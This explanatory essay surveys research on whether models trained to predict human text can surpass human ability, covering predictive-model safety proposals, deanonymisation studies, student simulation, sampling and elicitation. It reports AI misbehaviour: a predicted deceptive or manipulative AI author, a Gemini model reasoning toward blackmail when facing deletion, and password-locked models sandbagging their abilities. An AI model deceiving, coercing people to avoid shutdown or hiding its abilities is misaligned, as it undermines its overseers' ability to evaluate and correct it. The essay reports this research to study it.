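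If developers ask the model only about the near future, there is less time for someone to build a dangerous AI, but a great result is also less likely to come from people. Developers could split a project into small requests and run them in parallel. If each run independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a deceptive AI, 2,000 runs have about an 86% chance of doing so at least once. If the model already has the information to determine whether such AIs are likely, the runs are safe or unsafe together, and running more adds little risk. Developers couldn't feed the results of one run into the next, because a year's research appearing overnight would be evidence of an AI author.

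The prompt could instead make a well-behaved AI more likely by reporting that every major laboratory has adopted some safer method. But the developers would need to know such a method, and it might then be better to use it directly. Hubinger and colleagues also consider training only on older text or removing AI-written text, but a malign AI could still persuade people to write text that served its goals.

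A prediction can also change the outcome when people act on it. If a model forecasts a fall in share prices, investors may sell and cause the fall. A model that takes its own influence into account might choose forecasts that make the world easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AIs, which is harder to arrange than excluding only malign ones.

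### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these remedies use strange prompts, and training constrains a model's responses to such prompts the least. Two models could fit the training data equally well and still respond differently to a prompt unlike anything in it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that developers can't safely do anything with a model if all they know is that it was trained to predict.

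In one proposed test, researchers take an excerpt from an electromagnetism textbook and change the number of spatial dimensions to seven. The model might continue the text as science fiction, go back to the original textbook, or work out the correct physics in seven dimensions. The training data contains no such page, so it doesn't determine which of these the model would do. If the model worked out the physics, the unfamiliar input would have brought out, without retraining, an ability that the textbook's author may not have had.

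An unfamiliar input can also make a model less useful. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, although it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. It could judge an article inauthentic when dated 2050 but authentic again when dated 2100. It also judged a story about snow in New York in July to be authentic. A request for research from 2050 may therefore produce a present-day author's idea of the future, without drawing on any new ability.

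Ordinary sampling creates unfamiliar inputs too, because the model continues text it has just written. If it recognises the text as its own, whatever it writes next is a correct prediction of what it would write, so accuracy no longer restricts the output. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem for commercial reasons, since a model in that state would be useless.

They are less hopeful about a model that is unsure what its camera is. One model might predict what appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022, while another considers every process that could have generated its data. The training data leaves open which of the two models training will produce. The second might conclude that it is in a simulation run by somebody who wants to influence its predictions, which they call anthropic capture. Prompts can't rule this out, because anything a prompt describes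 could also happen in a simulation. They think that being confident of avoiding it will probably require tools for examining the model's internal workings. This is the most speculative of their concerns.

### When AIs write part of the record

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues expected AI-written text to accumulate online, making any given document more likely to have an AI author. In the illustration above, suppose AIs wrote 30% of the papers instead of 1%. The probability of an AI author would rise from 9% to 81% for the best paper of the year, and from 50% to 98% for the best of the decade. The same request for work of the same quality could therefore be fairly safe for one model and dangerous for its successor.

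This also weakens the original case for imitation. If the record includes proofs and programs by AIs that learned through reinforcement learning, a faithful imitator copies those AIs as well as humans. Its ordinary outputs may then exceed human ability, even if it has no hidden ability.

Developers also deliberately train new models on the answers of earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that this amounts to telling the new model to be the kind of entity the earlier one was. It adds that the new model probably learns from far more of its predecessor's writing than anyone has ever read by any other single person.

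Text about AIs matters as well as text by them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the material about AI systems. Adding more text about well-behaved AIs reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. This supports the idea that when a prompt calls for an AI, a model draws on the AIs in its training data. It also suggests that the predicted AI need not be malign. The experiment didn't test whether asking for better work makes a model more likely to predict an AI author.

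*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) uses the same idea to explain tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by Google DeepMind. The model often identified a test as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. In one test, where an AI facing deletion had material it could use for blackmail, the model's reasoning included the words "This perfectly fits the scenario." The essay argues that the model was continuing the most coherent story, not pursuing a stable goal. Gemini has had much training beyond prediction, so this is weak evidence about pure predictors.

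AI-written text may also weaken one argument that predictors are safe. Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor is unlikely to become deceptive, partly because predicting human text gives it little reason to learn about its own situation. But they note that a model could use knowledge of its own structure to predict other AIs. That knowledge becomes more useful as similar models write more of the text the model has to predict.

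### Whether the approach still applies

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues already doubted that everyone would keep to the limit. A team member might ask the model to predict share prices when they retire, or the lives of their great-grandchildren, and get the text a manipulative AI would write. Another company could soon have an equally capable model and use it less carefully. The proposal restricts how people use the model without changing its abilities, so a single careless prompt can get around the limit.

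Rubi Hudson, a co-author, reported in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that the idea had attracted little support and that most of the authors had moved on to other work. Hudson considered the arguments as strong as ever. Any agent that chooses actions by their consequences must be able to predict those consequences, so powerful predictors will exist whether or not anyone uses them for safety. But the same reasoning means that a little extra software can turn a predictor into an agent, and the company that builds the predictor would have to choose not to add it.

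A critic replied that it is hard to know which author and setting a prompt has selected. If developers try prompts until the answers look better, they are selecting for answers that look good, much as reinforcement learning does, and they no longer know what they asked for. The objection is serious because the method's safety depends on that knowledge. Hudson largely agreed about current models but expected more powerful predictors to arrive anyway and bring new dangers.

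Hubinger returned to the argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophic misalignment from prediction training alone from 5–10% to 1–5%, because such training had continued to produce predictors rather than agents as models grew much larger. This supports the claim that a base model is a predictor, but it doesn't show that every prediction is safe.

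He also stood by the argument that greater ability changes which characters a model can play well. A weak model plays a superintelligent AI badly, so reinforcement learning favours characters that resemble fictional AIs. A stronger model can better predict how a real superintelligence would behave, and training may then favour that character, whether it is aligned or not. He still accepts the diagnosis from 2023 but now looks mostly to other solutions. His list of research priorities includes training a model's character but not the careful choice of prompts.

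One commenter doubted that models would come to play such a character well. The training data contain no real superintelligence, so a model's guesses about one are more likely to sound clever than to be so. This is a good reason to doubt that the predicted AI would be far more capable than people. It is less reassuring about the AI's motives, because even a poor imitation of a malign AI could give harmful advice.

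## Do models of human text already infer more than people can?

Human writing contains many clues that readers miss. To measure how well language models use these clues, researchers have compared models with people at guessing the next word, predicting the results of experiments and identifying who wrote a text. Others have tested whether a model can pass for a less knowledgeable person.

When a model outperforms people, we learn most about imitation if it is a base model, because later training can add or suppress abilities. The model must also have inferred the answer instead of remembering it. Even when both conditions hold, a model may beat an expert because it has read more widely, which gives it an advantage over any individual but not over humanity as a whole.

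### Guessing the next word

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave people the task that base models train on. Sixty volunteers read passages from web pages, guessing each token before seeing it. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, a base model from 2020, got 56% right on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much, as seven people who played for about five hours still scored between 26% and 32%.

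Memorised text probably doesn't explain the gap between models and people. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters was right 54.5% of the time on passages from its training data and 54.7% on passages held back from it. A model that relied on memory would have done better on the training passages. Some of the gap came from splitting words into fragments, which people aren't used to guessing. When the researchers counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

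A second game tried to measure the players' probabilities as well as their best guesses. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but if h(x) is the player's probability for token x, and y is the token that actually came next, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ h(x)/h(y)

with the sum running over every token x. It is therefore enough to know how many times likelier the player finds each alternative than the true token. In 1,640 comparisons, 54 people judged the true token against alternatives drawn from the smallest version of GPT-2, and the researchers estimated the sum from those ratios. People did worse than that small model. This is weaker evidence than the first game, because players could choose from only eleven settings and some found the scoring hard to understand.

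GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones. They add that some tokens require very broad knowledge, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise suggests that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge than people do. The contest shows that base models are superhuman at their training task, but their advantage seems to come from broad knowledge and doesn't mean they could reason better than the players.

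Later work has compared human and model predictions indirectly. Psychologists have long estimated how predictable a word is by asking people to complete a sentence. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) reports that language models' probabilities predict how much effort readers spend on a word better than these human guesses do. The paper presents evidence that the models distinguish better between words of similar meaning and give more accurate probabilities to rare words. But part of the advantage comes from the survey method. If forty people complete a sentence, a word that would come up one time in a thousand will usually not appear in their answers, so the results don't distinguish it from an impossible word.

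### Predicting results before reading them

Someone who can predict an experiment's result from its description has learned something about the world as well as about language. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this ability with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each of its 200 cases pairs the abstract of a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* article with a still coherent version in which the researchers had changed the result. The 171 neuroscientists chose the version they thought was real. For the models, the researchers computed each version's perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per token) and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

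Guessing would score 50%. The neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% on the fifth of their answers where they reported the most expertise. The models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the human average. Base models did better than their chat versions, so the prediction stage alone was enough to produce this ability.

Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation and found none. Models did no better on articles from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online before training, than on later ones. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed the models only the sentences that differed between the two versions, so the models must also have used the background and methods. However, scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and the test can't rule out that their description of the background hints at it. A model that uses such hints has inferred something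 the experts missed, though not necessarily something about the brain.

The models also seem to have used different clues from the experts. The difficulty of questions correlated at 0.75 between one model and another, but at only 0.15 between models and people. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text with the order reversed also excelled at BrainBench. This bears on Christiano's distinction between a model that predicts by copying human reasoning and one that does its own useful thinking to predict, because a model trained on reversed text is unlikely to be following a scientist's train of thought.

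Outscoring an individual expert doesn't show that no human could do the task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that models can acquire research intuition more efficiently than people by reading countless papers. That would be an advantage in breadth, at least at first. But if a pattern shows up only across thousands of papers, more than anyone can read, breadth lets the model make an inference that no individual expert could.

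A harder test gave a much less impressive result. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology studies that appeared after March 2025, later than the models' training data. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. Experts got about 20% right, and fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer systems have since overtaken. The leading ones were not base models.

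The experts were much better than the models at judging which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated as impossible to predict without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. On BrainBench, however, models tended to be more accurate when the difference in perplexity between the two versions was larger. Luo and colleagues computed confidence from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A predictor may therefore hold information about its own reliability that its written answers don't convey.

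Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background knowledge selected by experts, which raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. When the models wrote their own background notes, accuracy often fell. BrainBench is good evidence that base models can beat experts at choosing between two finished abstracts, but *SciPredict* gives little reason to think that the models of early 2026 understood experiments better than the people who run them.

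### Working out who wrote it

The most striking results concern who wrote a text rather than its subject. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for a 2020 machine-learning conference, which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. One of the study's authors, who had been a program co-chair of the conference, ran this test alone so that nobody else would see the reviews.

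Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the comparison, was right for 5%. Guessing at random from the list of reviewers would be right about once in 3,300 tries. On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the correct username 31% of the time, or 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the past year. Across the public texts, when it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

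Nobody had published the answers, so the models can't have memorised them and must have recognised the reviewers from other writing. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 how well it knew various authors, giving it only their names. It then identified 92% of the stories by authors it claimed to know well, but less than 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all.

The study did not test people on the same task. A colleague who had read dozens of someone's reviews might recognise another one, so a person may be able to make each identification. But no person knows the prose of thousands of researchers well enough to do this across a whole conference, so the system's extreme breadth gives it a practical ability that no individual has.

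All of these models had training beyond prediction, and some of their success depended on reasoning at length before answering. For Reddit users that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. For very familiar users, it barely changed, from 88% to 89%. This suggests that the prediction stage supplied the knowledge of each writer, and that longer reasoning helped the model retrieve it for less familiar writers.

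The same study supports a premise of Hubinger and colleagues' warning about AI authors, which is that a predictor can tell when an AI probably wrote a text. Without that ability, it could not switch to predicting an AI. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

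The journalist Kelsey Piper had noticed the ability seven months earlier. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, she describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column, and of a college application essay she had written fifteen years before. Its explanations were often nonsense, such as a claim that effective altruists famously love a 1942 film. It failed to identify a friend of hers who publishes little, but it guessed two of that friend's close friends, apparently because the group write in similar styles.

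Her test was informal, and one reader suggested that Claude might have learned from earlier posts that Piper likes this guessing game. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the training data.

Models that can search the web need less prior knowledge of the writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent identified 226 users and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator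 would recognise the same signals but might need hours, so they describe the advance as a fall in cost rather than an inference beyond human ability.

Models can also infer facts about strangers. According to *SPARC* (2026), Staab and colleagues used 520 real Reddit profiles to show that language models can infer personal attributes without relying on word-for-word memory of the posts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison between base models and people. Given pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five human annotators correctly picked the man's post 60% of the time on 100 test examples. Base models reached 80% with a method in which the model labels the examples itself and looks for a set of labels that fit together.

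The annotators weren't specialists, so an expert in writing style might have closed some of that gap. The blog collection has been available to researchers since 2006, so a model might have seen some of the posts alongside the bloggers' details. Still, chat models did worse, as did prompts containing the annotators' labels. In this case, the people supervising the model would have underestimated it.

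Such inferences can rest on stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on text whose formal style suggested an older writer than the real one. The models misjudged the writer's age, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Formal writing and age often go together, so relying on the pattern lowers a predictor's average log loss. But the predictor will still misjudge the age of a teenager who writes formally, a mistake that someone who had met the writer would not make.

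### Playing a weaker pupil

An imitator can also outperform its demonstrator by not making the demonstrator's mistakes. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had models play the participants in four well-known experiments. Recent models reproduced the human findings in three of them, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, in which many people estimate a quantity and their errors partly cancel out. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave estimates too accurate to resemble those of a human crowd. Aher and colleagues called this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

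In the largest recent test, reported in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) collected 71,789 answers to reading-comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They then told models to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader who might not always be correct. They compared the spread of individual scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is zero when two distributions are identical. The reference for every comparison was one half of the pupils, whose scores averaged 0.687.

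| Who answered | Average share correct | Divergence from real pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.972 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 |

The real pupils made errors about twenty times as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash. By this measure, random guessing resembled the class more closely than any model did, and more capable models generally imitated the pupils less well.

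These models had all learned to follow instructions, and none had trained on the pupils' answers. The lack of such training matters because log loss penalizes this kind of mistake. A predictor that gave every answer a 98.5% chance of being right would have an average loss of 1.32 on these pupils, compared with 0.62 for one that used the true average of 68.7%. Even a predictor that gave every answer a 50% chance would have a loss of only 0.69. An imitator trained on enough pupils' answers would therefore learn how often they fail. Balog and Bakken's result shows that a prompt is a poor way to cap a chatbot's ability, but not that a trained imitator would have the same problem.

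Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each simulation had a detailed profile of what the child knew and which mistakes the child should keep making. The researchers examined 130 conversations, with 3,339 utterances by the simulated pupils, and classified the places where a pupil departed from its profile. In a subtraction exercise, 67% of these departures involved knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had, compared with 55% in a science exercise and 37% in simple addition. The researchers selected conversations with at least one departure, so these percentages don't show how often simulations fail overall.

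They also replayed the situations that had caused a pupil to be too clever. With GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction exercise, the failure recurred in 62% of trials when they gave the model only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when they also included the earlier conversation. A simulation can therefore pass a test of single questions and still be recognizable as a simulation in a longer exchange.

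In this study, more capable models generally stayed in character better, the reverse of what Balog and Bakken found. The instructions may explain the difference. Balog and Bakken's prompt left the model to work out which questions a ten-year-old would miss, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied the misconceptions. A stronger model is usually better at following a detailed description. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that fits this explanation. GPT-4 did not produce a plausible mix of students' programming errors by itself, but it did when the prompt listed the common errors and how often they occur. In Xu and colleagues' longer conversations, though, GPT-5.5 broke character slightly more often at high reasoning effort than with none.

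Other findings are mixed too. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites one study in which prompting alone produced graded levels of ability, but says that models have repeatedly been found to tend towards expert answers. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how many problems they solve and which errors they make. It describes a "competence paradox", in which a model's reasoning and helpfulness override the instruction to know less. The helpfulness comes largely from chat training, so a base model might be better at imitating weaker students.

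### A newer model continuing an older one

One small experiment did use a base model. In *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, Chopra (September 2026) tested whether a newer model could predict the writing of a much weaker one. He had GPT-2-medium, from 2019, write an article from each of twelve recent news headlines. He then gave the opening of each article to the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 and compared its continuation with GPT-2's.

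Qwen3's continuations overlapped more with GPT-2's hidden text than with what Qwen3 wrote from the headline alone. One GPT-2 article introduced a group of children with ADHD and a control group. In the hidden text, the children with ADHD had better IQ scores, and in Qwen3's continuation they outperformed the control group too. Chopra also added "Year: 20" to the end of finished articles and had Qwen3 complete the year. Qwen3 gave earlier years to GPT-2's articles than to its own, even after Chopra removed the articles that mentioned a year.

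Chopra calls the study quick and dirty, and twelve headlines are very few. Qwen3 had read GPT-2's opening before continuing it, which may explain the overlap, since any two continuations of the same opening will share names and topics. The dates are better evidence that Qwen3 recognised an older style. The imitation was also imperfect. After an opening about a town that votes on its bus timetable, GPT-2 continued with the empty phrase "bus is always there", while Qwen3 described a sensible online poll with a choice of departure times.

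### Weak answers from a strong system

Both outcomes of these tests count against the idea of a cap. When a model fails to imitate weaker people, its ordinary outputs exceed the cap without anyone trying to get around it. This is harmless when a user asks the model to imitate a fifth-grader and it reads almost perfectly, but it could matter if a developer relied on the prompt "a competent chemist of average ability" to keep a model's chemistry at that level.

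When the imitation succeeds, weak answers are poor evidence of what the system could do. Balog and Bakken's remedy was to let the model extract only a limited number of facts from each passage, to mimic a child's working memory, and make it answer from those facts alone. This brought the simulated scores significantly closer to those of real pupils. A tester who saw only the answers might conclude that the system read like a ten-year-old, although the underlying model was as capable as before and would answer almost every question correctly if given the whole passage.

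A trained imitator's limits could lie inside the network, where they would be harder to notice. For example, a tester could confirm that the imitator of the pupil who drops the carry matches her record exactly, and still not know that it can add perfectly. Developers face the same difficulty. In Wen and colleagues' blog experiment, prompts built on the annotators' judgments brought out less than the base model could do. To find out what abilities an imitator has, developers have to try to draw them out.

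## What sampling, search and further training draw out of an imitator

The cheapest way to look for hidden ability is to leave the network's parameters alone and draw more samples. Suppose an imitator solves programming problems of a certain kind 2% of the time, and a test program can tell which solutions work. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

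An imitator that nearly always fails becomes part of a system that nearly always succeeds, without any further training.

### Many tries at the same problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling on a set of reported faults in real software. With one sample per fault, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them. With 250 samples, it fixed 56% at least once. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

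These figures also show where the simple formula fails. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing every fault, 250 independent tries would fix nearly all of them. It fixed fewer because its chance varies between faults and is close to zero for many. When a network processes a problem wrongly, the same error usually affects every sample.

If an imitator's average success rate is 2%, the benefit of repeated sampling depends on how that success is spread across problems. If it has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each try, it will solve about 98% of them with 200 samples per problem. If it has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, it will solve only about 50%. And if it always solves one problem in fifty and never solves the others, extra samples add nothing.

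Selection also has a strict limit. Picking the best of 200 samples can make any particular output at most 200 times as likely, so an answer that the imitator gives once in a million tries would still be picked at most once in 5,000 rounds. Success also depends partly on the checker. Someone who tries random codes on a four-digit lock will eventually open it without knowing anything about the code, because the lock rejects the wrong ones. Success after many tries is therefore weaker evidence of the imitator's ability than success after a few.

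### Voting when nobody can check

Without a checker, developers can take the most common answer. Suppose an imitator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. The majority of 21 independent samples is right with probability

Σ C(21, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.97

where k runs from 11 to 21 and C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 21. This is also why a vote brings out the perfect adder in the imitator of the pupil who drops the carry. But voting amplifies whatever the imitator says most often. If it is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 21 lowers that to about 17%.

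In practice, the gains from voting can be modest. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave the base model Qwen3-4B-Base 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Single samples were right 10% of the time. Voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, was right on 17% of the problems, though on those from 2023 it did slightly worse than a single sample. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 30% of the problems, so a perfect checker, able to pick out a correct answer whenever there was one, would have gained about three times as much as voting. Even 30% is far below the 81% that 16 tries would give if every problem had the same 10% chance of being solved on each try.

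### Search and the case of AlphaGo

A search program evaluates unfinished work, so it can abandon a bad beginning and use its computing time on a better one. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict skilled human players' moves, using about 30 million positions from online games. It predicted correctly 57% of the time. They then trained another network on games the program played against itself, to estimate which side would win from a given position. During a match, the imitator supplied plausible moves, and a search followed their consequences many moves ahead, using the second network's estimates to decide which lines to pursue.

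The imitator alone was much weaker than the complete AlphaGo program. Much of the program's strength came from search, self-play games and the exact rules of Go, which determine the winner without human judgement. AlphaGo therefore shows how strong a system containing an imitator can become, but it is poor evidence that the imitator had superhuman ability all along.

The developers also used reinforcement learning to improve a copy of the imitator. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but the original worked better inside the search. The developers suspected this was because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves. Reinforcement learning can cause a similar loss of variety in language models.

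### Less randomness, better play

Imitators can sometimes beat all their demonstrators without search or a checker. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes outplay everyone in the record. They proved that sampling at a low temperature can produce this effect. Sampling at temperature T raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a low T favours the likeliest moves. Suppose ten players each blunder in a different one of ten positions. In every position, nine of the ten choose a good move, so an imitator that learned their combined probabilities and always takes the likeliest move never blunders. The method amounts to a vote among the demonstrators, so it fails when most of them make the same mistake. It also doesn't teach the imitator moves beyond those the players would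 make.

### Sharpening whole answers

Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities one token at a time, and the likeliest next word doesn't always begin the likeliest solution. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think*, sharpened the probabilities of whole answers instead:

new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^α

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that sharpening whole answers favours tokens that lead to a few very likely continuations over tokens that lead to many mediocre ones. Suppose an imitator starts with method A 60% of the time, then chooses equally among six continuations. The other 40% of the time it starts with method B, which it always continues in the same way. Sharpening each token with a power of 4 makes it choose A 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers with the same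 power makes it choose B 98% of the time, because the one B answer has a probability of 0.4 and each A answer only 0.1.

No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the rewrites that the model rates as more probable. On single attempts, base models sampled this way did about as well as models trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes better. The base models received no further training and no information about which answers were right. Karan and Du concluded that ordinary sampling leaves much of a base model's ability unused. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of their method that runs 7 to 40 times faster with comparable accuracy.

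Later tests suggest that the gain depends on the difficulty of the problems. On 500 easier competition problems, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. With eight attempts at each problem, the sharpened model solved 400 and the base model solved 408, so the method had made the model succeed more regularly on problems it could already solve. On the AIME problems it brought no consistent improvement. The researchers limited answers to 8,192 tokens, and the sharpened model failed to reach a final answer on these problems almost twice as often as the base model.

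A much simpler change brought out more ability on the AIME. After reinforcement learning, the model usually opened its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". The researchers forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it write the rest. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The opening word may have changed the kind of author whose text the model was continuing.

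### Models trained to act weak

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt or sampling method reaches. To measure how well it does so, researchers need models that they know have a given ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models by training them to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong answers without using the password.

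A single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one hidden skill could unlock another that had a different password.

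These demonstrations came from stronger systems or from answer keys. Someone looking for superhuman ability in an imitator would have no such demonstrations, because no human could write them. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked models surpassed that model but often stayed well below the level of their hidden ability. A developer who tested an imitator with human demonstrations could likewise underestimate it.

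Rewards can get around this problem if someone can recognise a correct answer, even without being able to produce it. In coding and in explaining faults in code, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability without demonstrations. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, which rarely solved a problem and so left little success to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered none of the abilities of a model trained to produce random tokens unless given the password, although the password would still have brought them out. Failing to elicit an ability is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

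Natural hidden abilities might be harder to release than these artificial ones. The researchers hid the abilities by fine-tuning, which often makes only shallow changes that more fine-tuning can easily undo. In a simple task with small networks, models that had learned the lock from the start of training did unlock, but they needed two to four times as much data. The researchers had also trained the models to produce strong answers when given the password. If an imitator of club players computes grandmaster moves only to help predict what club players will do, it has not been trained to play those grandmaster moves.

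Newer methods change only selected parts of the network. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. ("Sandbagging" means performing below one's ability on purpose.) Altering a few circuits recovered about as much hidden ability as fine-tuning did. For writing code, the method worked on models specialised in code but was unreliable on a general reasoning model.

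*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) makes targeted changes to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, this recovered more ability from four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did from sixteen, and the results varied less between runs. Limiting how many examples an outsider can collect would therefore be a weak defence if the outsider could change the network.

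### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers have greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training doesn't need a human who can solve the problem, so human ability doesn't directly limit it. Researchers disagree about whether the training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had or teaches new ones.

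In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

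| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable on a single try but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 2024 AIME, the base version of one model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The retrained version solved 19, all of which the base version had also solved.

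A model that guesses often enough will get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had written at least one sound solution to five of six such AIME problems, leaving out a seventh that was ambiguous. It also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the retrained model wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that the further training makes good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of it.

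By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised the smaller model's success rate both on a single try and over many tries, which suggests that it had learned something new. This was also imitation, but of a more capable AI.

### Longer training

In 2025, NVIDIA researchers published ProRL, a much longer programme of reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. They argued that such training expands the limits of a model's reasoning, especially in subjects where the base model was weak.

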